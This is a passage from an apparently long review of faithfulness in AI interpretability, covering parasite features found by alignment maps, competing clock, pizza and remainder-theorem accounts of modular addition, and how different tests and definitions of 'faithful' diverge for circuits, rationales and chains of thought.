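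The linear map does better on this check because its score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear maps in this case for that reason, but cannot formalise the intuition. But the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map too had learned some of the task.

### Parasite features

Some of the same researchers later showed that linear maps can also give false results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an imaginary example in which they add one neuron to a language model that handles English verbs correctly. The neuron is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no connections to later layers, so it doesn't change the model's outputs.

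Suppose the model also has a direction that controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". After "The man next to the counter", the gender neuron is at −1 and the verb direction at −0.5. After "The woman next to the counter", the gender neuron is at +1 and the verb direction is still at −0.5. The model correctly continues both with "is".

A map can replace these two numbers with their sum and difference, as with the two neurons earlier. This is a rotation, apart from a change of scale.

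| | Gender | Verb | Sum | Difference (gender − verb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Woman | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

After the swap, the verb direction is positive and the model outputs "The man next to the counter are". Swapping in the opposite direction makes it output "is". The test seems to have found a variable through which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the gender neuron affects nothing in the model. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

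Any linear map that swaps one number changes the base activations $h_b$ to

$$h_b+\big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where $h_s$ is the source's activations, $r$ is the direction in which the map compares the two inputs, and $w$ is the direction in which it moves the base. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same. Other invertible linear maps need only satisfy $r\cdot w=1$, so they can compare inputs by gender alone and push the verb as hard as necessary. Sutter and colleagues proved that a parasite feature exists for such maps whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and a different direction steers the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, because a rotation cannot amplify a small difference.

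### Parasites in real models

The search for parasite features in real models used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the whole set of activations, then apply a further linear map to two of the resulting numbers. In Pythia-1B, they made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with strong effects across layers, while rotations had weaker and less consistent effects. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a swap using the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a swap using a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12, so rotations alone may be enough to find parasites there.

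Nobody would propose that gender decides whether an English verb is plural, so that parasite would mislead no one. Two-digit addition is more worrying because the proposed variable is plausible. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so a person carries a one into the tens. An earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that a model uses a variable for this carry. If it does, the answer to 27 + 64 should change from 91 to 81 when the variable is replaced with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry. Rotations had not revealed such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps appeared to.

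Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that it is a parasite. They could train maps in which a carry changed the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and each worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition has a variable that adds 7 when there is a carry. They also plotted the two numbers that the map uses and found that the inputs differed in one direction while the outputs changed in a perpendicular one. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, inputs calling for a plural verb already lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

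Finally, they removed both dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. This is good evidence that the model hardly uses these dimensions, although removing random pairs of dimensions did even less harm. Models can also compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2's backup heads do when researchers disable the name mover heads.

### The dispute over spurious directions

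Makelov and colleagues had already described a similar illusion. According to Sutter and colleagues, it combines two directions in the activations: one that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but is normally dormant. Moving the activations along a mixture of the two activates the dormant pathway, which changes the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues considered this unfaithful because it relies on a part of the activations that later layers ignore.

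Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that relying on an ignored part is not a fault in itself. Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers. Suppose a network stores a real variable by setting two neurons both to 1 or both to −1, and later layers read only the first. The direction that carries the variable runs diagonally, and half of it has no effect on the output. Swapping values along the diagonal would still swap the real variable. They also argued that the illusions might come from particular ways of evaluating interventions.

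*Parasite Features* avoids this objection by attributing the fault to joining two directions that are causally unrelated in the model's normal operation. That seems a better diagnosis, but it is hard to apply because the paper doesn't formally define "unrelated". It suggests that directions may be unrelated if they concern things that have no connection in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or if they don't interact inside the model.

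The first sign should carry less weight, because it assumes that a competent model connects only things that a sensible person would connect. The bank's model connected postcodes with repayment, and other models have learned much stranger connections. Rejecting an explanation because the connection sounds odd means judging its faithfulness by its plausibility. The second sign concerns the model itself, and the experiments on addition are closer to testing it.

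### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. A complete claim that a network implements an algorithm must therefore specify the class, such as rotations. Under this definition, the theorem about unrestricted maps shows that the class of all maps is far too large, but leaves open whether a smaller class gives useful results.

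They connect the choice of class with what it takes for an internal state to represent something, for which they adopt three conditions: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. The spare gender neuron carries information about gender but fails the second condition, because the model never uses it. The activations of an untrained Pythia model also fail the second condition, because they contain the order of the names but the model can't do anything useful with it.

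However, researchers often test whether a model uses some information by changing it and checking whether the output changes, and a parasite feature passes that test. Requiring that the model use the information helps only if researchers also check what happens in ordinary runs, for instance by removing the information.

Restricting maps too tightly can hide things that a network really does. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the activation. A linear map cannot separate the two. In 2025 they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although some variables take up several dimensions. That same year, Sutter and colleagues advised researchers to use linear maps when they have reason to think the information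 is stored linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. Researchers faced the same problem in an older debate about probes, the simple formulas they fit to activations, and never settled it.

### Trying new inputs

A map that works like a table of answers should fail on inputs outside the table. In one experiment on the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another. The IIA was low, so the map had depended on the particular names. The main experiments used a much easier test, with new sentences but the same names. Geiger and colleagues also think questions about implementation are best studied together with generalization and prediction.

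New inputs don't expose every false alignment, though. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The answer should depend on the adjectives. The researchers trained a map that made the answer depend instead on whether the noun was about entertainment or food, then tested the map on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data. A swap still made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other one.

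The map carried over because the model's activations distinguish entertainment from food for "concert" and "breakfast" as well as for "movie" and "dinner". Testing on new words can reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but it cannot establish that the model uses this distinction when nothing is swapped.

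## Modular addition described at several levels

Before an alignment map can connect an algorithm's variables to a network, someone has to decide how much detail the algorithm should contain. This choice matters for networks trained on modular addition, which researchers have described in at least three ways, each with good evidence. It is not obvious which of these descriptions conflict.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Most of the networks in these studies learn it for a larger clock, often one with 59 or 113 hours. The networks receive each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they have to learn from examples that 8 lies between 7 and 9.

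### Clocks and pizzas

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it learned to add the rest. They concluded that the model places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

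The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

For 270° and 150° these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs and $w$ is the angle that one hour covers. The right answer scores highest, but some wrong ones score almost as well, so the network uses five circles, each with its own $w$ (its frequency). It adds up the scores from all five, and only the right answer gets the top score on every circle.

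A formula with five adjustable weights, one for each circle, explains 95% of the variance in the network's 1,442,897 output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network clearly worse. Keeping only those five cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70%, so the parts of the output that the formula leaves out seem to be mostly noise.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They also found another, the pizza algorithm, in a transformer whose attention weights they held constant. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5, the average lies at 210°, halfway between their angles, and doubling that gives 420°, which again means 2.

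The averaging method is weak on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because they all average to the centre. Modulo 12, for example, 3 and 9 add up to 0 while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same average. The method's score is the clock's score multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which is 1 for equal inputs and 0 for opposite ones.

Researchers can therefore tell the two algorithms apart by deleting all but one of the circles. A pizza network should then fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other, while a clock network's accuracy should not depend on the distance between the numbers. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in the constant-attention network, which then got only 32.8% of pairs right, and the clock pattern in an ordinary transformer. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's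 scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

### One algorithm for every network?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both kinds of network follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us replace a sum on a 12-hour clock with sums on a 3-hour clock and a 4-hour clock, because 3 × 4 = 12 and the two numbers have no common factor other than 1. On both small clocks, 9 + 5 comes to 2. The hours from 0 to 11 that equal 2 on the 3-hour clock are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that equal 2 on the 4-hour clock are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists, so 9 + 5 is 2 on the 12-hour clock.

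A 67-hour clock can't be split this way because 67 is prime, but a neuron whose response rises and falls like a wave can split it approximately. A wave with 11 peaks around the clock repeats about every six hours. If the neuron's response to 0 is 1, its responses to 6, 12 and 18 are 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96, and its response to 3 is negative. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that get nearly the same response, such as 0, 6, 12 and 18, an approximate coset. Each group of neurons favours one set of possible answers, and the right answer is where the sets overlap.

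McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons of networks with and without attention, from one to four layers deep. Replacing the neurons with the fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged, though the deeper layers of transformers needed a second type of wave. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the clock's size, as their theory predicts, except in the simplest networks, which had one hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers. These networks used about half as many frequencies as the clock has hours, and the researchers don't know why adding a layer reduces the number.

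In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally in practice. They examined the inputs to neurons at one frequency in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the attention layer had already added the angles, these inputs would have formed a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, which is what averaging points on a circle produces.

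This is strong evidence against one version of the clock, but the two types of network are not identical. Zhong and colleagues had tested whether small changes to either input affect the output in the same way, as they should if the network only averages the inputs. That test still clearly separates the two types in the new paper's own tables. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also receive a signal that already depends on the sum. The disc does not refute Nanda and colleagues either, because they found the completed sum in the neurons' outputs, not their inputs.

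Later papers give different accounts. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats the clock and the pizza as different algorithms, while the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the trigonometric account as the one networks learn.

### Marr's three levels

Some of these accounts are compatible because they describe the network at different levels. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

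| Level | Question | Descriptions of modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why does the strategy work? | "It adds"; the approximate Chinese remainder theorem |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, and how does it represent the numbers? | Rotation with sines and cosines; clock; pizza |
| Implementation | In what medium? | The weights, and the chips that multiply them |

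In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) apply the levels to human thought in a similar way. They argue that logic and grammar can describe the problems minds solve even if the processes that solve them are not symbolic.

Two networks can therefore differ at one level and agree at another. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied a network that has no attention and receives the two numbers side by side. It keeps both points instead of averaging them, but its output scores still form a ring, like those of the other networks. This agreement is informative because a network does not have to use circles. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, only 34% met their strict standard for arranging numbers in circles.

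McCracken and colleagues place their account at the computational level. But it also describes steps, such as finding where several sets overlap, so it belongs near the border with the algorithmic level.

Three levels may also be too few. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling of the angle by listing the neurons' outputs for every input, which does not show how the neurons double it. One possible method uses $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ as an approximation to $\cos 2t$. At 210° it gives 0.37, while the exact value is 0.5. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated circuits in real networks. So even within the algorithmic level, one description can have a single step where another has many. Sun and Toneva define a shared interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because definitions without one gave absurd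 results about which networks are equivalent.

### Variables, interventions and inputs

These cases suggest a more precise way to state what faithfulness means. An explanation $E$ mentions certain variables $V$, such as the angle of the sum. A researcher tests it with a set of interventions $I$ (including "change nothing") on a range of inputs $X$. The explanation is faithful relative to these three choices to the degree that the network's variables take the values that $E$ predicts:

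$$\text{faithfulness}(E;V,I,X)=\text{share of } (x,i)\in X\times I \text{ for which } V_{\text{network}}(x,i)\approx V_E(x,i).$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where the interventions swap states and the researcher checks only the output. The alignment map for the variables must also have limited power, because almost any algorithm would pass with an unlimited map.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of "explanatory faithfulness" is less relative than this. An explanation is faithful on a given set of inputs to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer. They distinguish this from merely producing the same outputs, and argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation for others to match. But if the algorithmic level has several degrees of detail, researchers must still specify which one an explanation should match.

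*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) provides a good test, because it applies a new kind of intervention to the network of Nanda and colleagues. The intervention moves the representation of a number by tiny amounts in every direction, including to positions that don't correspond to any number. If the network combined rotations exactly, a tiny circle of such positions would come out as a circle. It typically came out as an ellipse, 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide, depending on the frequency. At 1% to 21% of the points tested, it was also mirrored.

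Under the pizza algorithm, the shape should be an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Doubling an angle without changing the distance from the centre doubles a small shape's length around the circle but leaves its length outwards unchanged.

Measurements of the network, though, fit the clock algorithm better. The extra factor in the pizza algorithm weakens the signal for inputs that are far apart, so if the network used that algorithm, a wave that depends only on the sum would explain about 81% of the variance in the signals that the network reads from its neurons. Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 98%.

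| Test | Ideal clock | Ideal pizza | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the sum alone explains, on real numbers | 100% | 81% | 93–98% |
| Length of the ellipse divided by its width, after tiny movements | 1 | 2 | 1.9–2.6 |

The table shows that the better description can depend on the intervention. It doesn't prove that this network is part pizza, because the pizza column follows from the algorithm's formula and a ratio near 2 could have other causes. Neither ideal algorithm predicts the mirror images. Fuentes and colleagues consider their result consistent with the earlier account, which was about the 113 numbers and the removal of frequencies. That seems right, but the account is known to be faithful only within that scope.

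### Faithful explanations that explain little

A complete list of the weights is faithful for every variable, intervention and input, because using it to make predictions means running the network. But it explains very little, like the printout of the loan model's numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know essentially everything about a network at the implementation level and still don't understand it.

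The description "It adds" has the opposite fault. It is true of the clock network, the pizza network and a suitably programmed calculator, but it has no variables between the inputs and the answer, so it can't be used to predict the effect of changing a particular neuron.

Both get a perfect score on the definition above, at least while the network is intact, so a faithfulness score also needs to measure how informative the explanation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A good explanation is much shorter than what it explains and helps people predict new cases. Five weights that account for most of the variation in over a million scores are a good example. Being short is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

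### Whether the choice of level is arbitrary

If faithfulness is always relative to a choice of variables, interventions and inputs, a careless or dishonest researcher could make that choice afterwards to suit the explanation. For example, the bank's false letter about income would pass if the bank tested it only on pairs of applicants where the richer one also lives in an approved area.

But once someone has made these choices, the network determines the result. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are facts. Faithfulness is likewise relative without being arbitrary, so a claim of faithfulness is incomplete until it specifies the variables, interventions and inputs. Researchers should preferably choose these before the test and justify them by the explanation's use, much as Shanklin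 and colleagues recommended for refusal letters. More than one explanation may still fit at the specified level, as many did for the XOR networks.

Accounts at two levels can also predict different results for the same intervention. Suppose someone deletes all but one circle from a pizza network for a 12-hour clock and asks it for 3 + 9. "It adds" predicts 0, if the claim covers damaged networks. The pizza algorithm predicts that the network cannot distinguish 0 from 10. Experiments by Zhong and colleagues support the pizza algorithm's prediction. A defender of "it adds" may fairly reply that the claim is only about the intact network, but this narrows the claim. That reply would not work if the intact network still answered 0 after someone replaced the 9 with an 8.

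A more detailed account is not always better supported. The disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found is evidence against the claim that the attention layer finishes adding the angles, but not against the less detailed claim that the network has the angle of the sum by the time it scores the answers.

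## How the meaning of "faithful" differs across the cases

Researchers have chosen different variables, interventions and inputs for each kind of explanation, so "faithful" has not meant the same thing in every case.

| Explanation | What it makes claims about | What it must match | Over which inputs | Usual test | What makes it plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heat map | Which words the model relied on | Responses to changed inputs or weights | One text | Compare with gradients and deletion; substitute other weights | Dark shading on words a reader would pick |
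| Rationale | Which words decided the answer | Responses to changed inputs | One text | Delete the words, or keep only them | Overlap with a human rationale |
| Surrogate model | What rule links inputs to outputs | Outputs | All inputs, or those near one case | Count agreements | A short, familiar rule |
| Self-explanation | Why the model gave its answer | Responses to changed inputs | One question and its variants | Plant a hint; predict related answers | Fluent reasons that raters like |
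| Neuron label | What activates a unit, and often what the unit does | Internal states, then effects on the output | Sampled texts | Predict activations; swap them | A tidy category |
| Description of an activation | What an internal state represents | Internal state | One point in one text | Rebuild the activation from the text | It sounds like a sensible thought |
| Circuit | Which parts produce a behaviour, and what each does | Outputs, then steps | Prompts from a few templates | Disable the other parts | Roles a person would recognise |
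| Algorithm located by an alignment map | Which steps the network follows, and where | Responses to state swaps | All inputs for XOR, sampled ones for language | Interchange intervention accuracy | A method a person would use |
| Algorithm at a chosen level of detail | The steps, down to that level | Internal states and steps | All pairs of numbers | Fit formulas to activations; remove frequencies | Textbook mathematics |

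### Same outputs or same steps

The main division in the table is between matching what a model does and matching how it does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the first behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. For example, a description of selection sort is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to a program that runs insertion sort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the paper on GPT-2's name circuit for the behavioural sense and give Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example of explanatory faithfulness.

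A model's responses to changed inputs count as behaviour, since a researcher can test them without examining the network's internals. A neuron label is harder to classify because it can correctly describe an internal state without describing the computational step that follows.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has one ideal explanation, and they base this view on an argument from the philosophy of science. Some philosophers argue that if our best theories were far from the truth, their success at predicting new results would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue likewise that if an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent something, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be wrong.

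This is a good reason to think such an explanation is roughly right, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can succeed. The XOR networks had many explanations with perfect scores, and at least two were wrong about what happens when two states change at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests in current use may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness. They also hold that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. The two views are compatible if there is one target and people need more or less precise approximations of it.

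Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, developed the idea further, with Ayonrinde among the authors. They doubt that layers are the right units to compare. Designers can often spread a computation over many layers or pack it into few, and some circuits cross several layers, so the third step of a correct explanation need not happen in the third layer. They divide a network into functional parts instead, and require the description of each part to be detailed enough that someone could rebuild what the part does. In simplified notation, for every part $f$ that the explanation covers,

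$$d(f,\hat f)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\hat f$ is the part rebuilt from its description, $d$ measures the difference between the two, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error the user will accept. The description "a mathematical function" is true of every part but fails, because nobody could rebuild anything from it. Among the explanations that pass, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest.

They call this compositional faithfulness and argue that it covers both earlier kinds, because someone who can rebuild every part can assemble the parts and get the model's outputs. This is true when $\epsilon$ is zero, but with a nonzero tolerance, small errors can grow. If the first part is off by 0.01 and ten later parts each double what they receive, the output is off by 10.24.

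The descriptions of activations show another gap in the definition, which requires only that some way of rebuilding the parts exists. A codebook that pairs each part with a false sentence would seem to satisfy the definition, unless the person rebuilding the parts has to read the sentences in their ordinary sense. Gauderis and colleagues say that researchers must check labels against what the parts do, but they leave describing and validating the parts for later.

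They also make the choice of $d$ explicit. If $d$ compares the parts only on natural inputs, a good score shows that the explanation fits ordinary behaviour. The score can show that the explanation also gets the causes right only if $d$ covers interventions.

### Meanings in language processing

Most work on faithfulness in language processing has been less formal than this. Lyu and colleagues found no agreed formal definition in their survey. Researchers usually let the test they happen to use define the word, so their results often can't be compared. The survey sorts the tests into six families:

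- *Axiomatic tests* check a rule that every faithful explanation should obey, for instance that it should change when someone randomises the model's weights.
- *Predictive power tests* measure how well the explanation helps someone predict the model's decisions.
- *Robustness tests* check that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations.
- *Perturbation tests* remove the parts of the input that the explanation calls important and measure the change in output.
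- *White-box tests* use data or models built so that the right explanation is known.
- *Human perception tests* compare the explanation with what people consider important.

Lyu and colleagues recommend the axiomatic, predictive and white-box tests, preferably more than one. They don't recommend robustness as a measure of faithfulness, and they say that comparison with people measures only plausibility.

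They are cautious about perturbation tests, partly because these are somewhat circular. Deleting words and watching the output is itself a method of explanation, so the test uses one method as the standard for judging the others. Deletion also produces odd inputs. Hooker and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by removing the supposedly important parts of images and retraining the classifier, although this meant testing a different classifier from the one being explained. The retrained classifiers were still fairly accurate with 90% of the input removed, which suggests that accuracy fell so much in earlier tests partly because the altered images were odd.

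The recommended tests have limits too. An explanation can help someone predict a model's answer by giving it away. When a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" in the explanation is often enough to reveal the model's answer. And a method that finds the right answer in a simplified white-box setting may fail on a real model.

None of the six families directly compares the steps in an explanation with the network's activations, but newer work does. For chains of thought, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes contextual tests, which change the text, from parametric tests, which make the model unlearn what a reasoning step says. A third group, mechanistic tests, compares the written reasoning with internal features or circuits.

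### "It decided on the word 'awful'"

Suppose a classifier gives the review "An awful film, and far too long" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The explanation is "it based its decision on the word 'awful'". These are invented results for several tests of that explanation.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "awful" | Probability falls to 0.40 | Pass |
| Keep only "awful" | Probability is 0.93 | Pass |
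| Late in the network, replace the state at "awful" with the one from "A superb film, and far too long" | Probability stays at 0.94 | Fail |
| Do the same at the comma | Probability falls to 0.15 | The later layers read the comma |
| Compare with a person who marked "awful" | F1 is 1 | Match |
| Compare with a person who marked "awful" and "far too long" | F1 is 0.40 | Partial match |
| Compare with a person who marked only "far too long" | F1 is 0 | Miss |

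As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the first two tests correspond to two ways to read a rationale: the answer depends on the word, or the word is enough to support the answer. If the numbers in a heat map are also supposed to predict changes in the output, a score of 0.9 for "awful" would be too high, because deleting the word lowered the probability by only 0.55.

The explanation fails the third test because the network's early layers store the negative sentiment of "awful" at the comma, and the later layers use the information stored there. This part of the example has a basis in real models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that information about sentiment gathers at commas and periods, although punctuation is neither positive nor negative. In one experiment, the periods could matter up to 15% more than the phrases before them.

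So the sentence is true if it means that the answer depended on "awful", but false if it means that the final layers read the verdict from that word. The first meaning is enough for a film director who wants to know what hurt the score, but an engineer who wants to edit the network needs to know that the final layers read the verdict from the comma.

In the last three rows, the score goes from 1 to 0 because a different person does the highlighting, while the model and the explanation stay the same.

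### Who chose the explanation

Plausibility affects all these cases whenever a person, or a judge trained on people's preferences, selects, names or rewards an explanation. Someone who reports one explanation of an XOR network has chosen it from thousands that passed the same tests, and will naturally prefer one that makes sense. A neuron's label has to be a phrase that people already understand, whether or not any such phrase describes exactly what the neuron responds to.

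Reward models can have the same effect on self-explanations even when nobody reads them. So can the Claude-written summaries from which the verbalizers first learn to describe activations.

Attention weights are the closest to an exception, since the model computes them and nobody picks them. Plausibility becomes a factor when a reader sees a sensible word shaded in the heat map and takes the shading as a reason for the model's output.

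### Whether the check fits the claim

The cases differ more in whether anyone can check the explanation without relying on the people or models that produced it, and in whether the check tests the claim that readers take from the explanation.

Some tests of faithfulness fit the explanation's claim well. Planting a hint in a prompt directly tests whether a model's self-explanation reports the hint's influence. Deleting a circle from a modular addition network should have a different effect depending on whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

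More often, the check is valid but tests a claim related to the one the explanation makes. Counting how often a surrogate agrees with the model compares their outputs, not their reasons. Predicting a neuron's activations tests a description of what the neuron responds to, but not of what it does. Disabling the other heads can show that the heads in the name circuit are enough for the task without showing that they are labelled correctly. Tests that rebuild activations or swap states can be even weaker, since false descriptions and untrained networks have scored well on them.

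*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) finds a similar gap in tests of self-explanations. Most check whether the answer changes and whether the text mentions the cause, but not whether the cause affected the computation that produced the explanation. A model might write "because of the word 'awful'" simply because explanations of bad reviews usually sound like that, and be right by luck.

Sometimes an explanation cannot be checked independently. People outside the company that makes COMPAS cannot compare an explanation of it with its formula, and nobody can look up whether a model believes it is being tested.

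### One definition or several

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single concept, and that measures of it differ only in details that have to be specified for each use of an explanation. Similarly, people can agree on what "accurate" means but disagree about whether a world map is accurate if it shows areas correctly and distances badly. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common form and found that all eight use the model's scores on the original input and on other inputs to evaluate an explanation.

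That argument is convincing for the eight measures, but all of them are behavioural. Shanklin and colleagues say a real dispute about the concept would be about which facts count, for example if one side required the model's internal computation to run through the explanation and the other required only that removing the explanation lower the score. That dispute closely resembles the split between explanatory and behavioural faithfulness. A shared definition would therefore have to settle it or be loose enough to include both sides, as "accurately reflects how the model produced its output" is.

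There is also some evidence that different measures assess something in common. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes training models on either contextual or parametric measures and testing them on the other kind. Training on contextual measures improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases, and training on parametric measures improved contextual faithfulness in 47 of 55. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) goes further and treats several tests of chains of thought as forms of a single property, self-consistency. However, the thesis that includes the training study reports that gains on one contextual measure did not reliably carry over to others, and concludes that researchers should treat the measures as a family.

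The argument for several names is that "faithful" covers different properties, and results depend on which one is measured. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify the same chains of thought and got faithfulness rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. One model ranked first by one method and seventh by another. As in *Lie to Me*, the methods differed in whether merely mentioning the hint was enough to count as faithful. Separate names for the two properties would stop people from comparing the percentages.

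Even when faithfulness is divided into narrower properties, two measures of the same property can still disagree. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides the faithfulness of a chain of thought into sufficiency, completeness and necessity, and measures necessity in two ways. When the researchers compared two models whose order they could predict, one measure gave the expected order and the other gave the reverse.

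It seems best to keep "faithful" for the general requirement and to state the specific claim when reporting a result. Saying "the circuit is 87% faithful" can lead readers to believe the whole story about name movers. A report could avoid this by saying "these heads keep 87% of the preference for the right name when we replace the other heads' outputs with averages."
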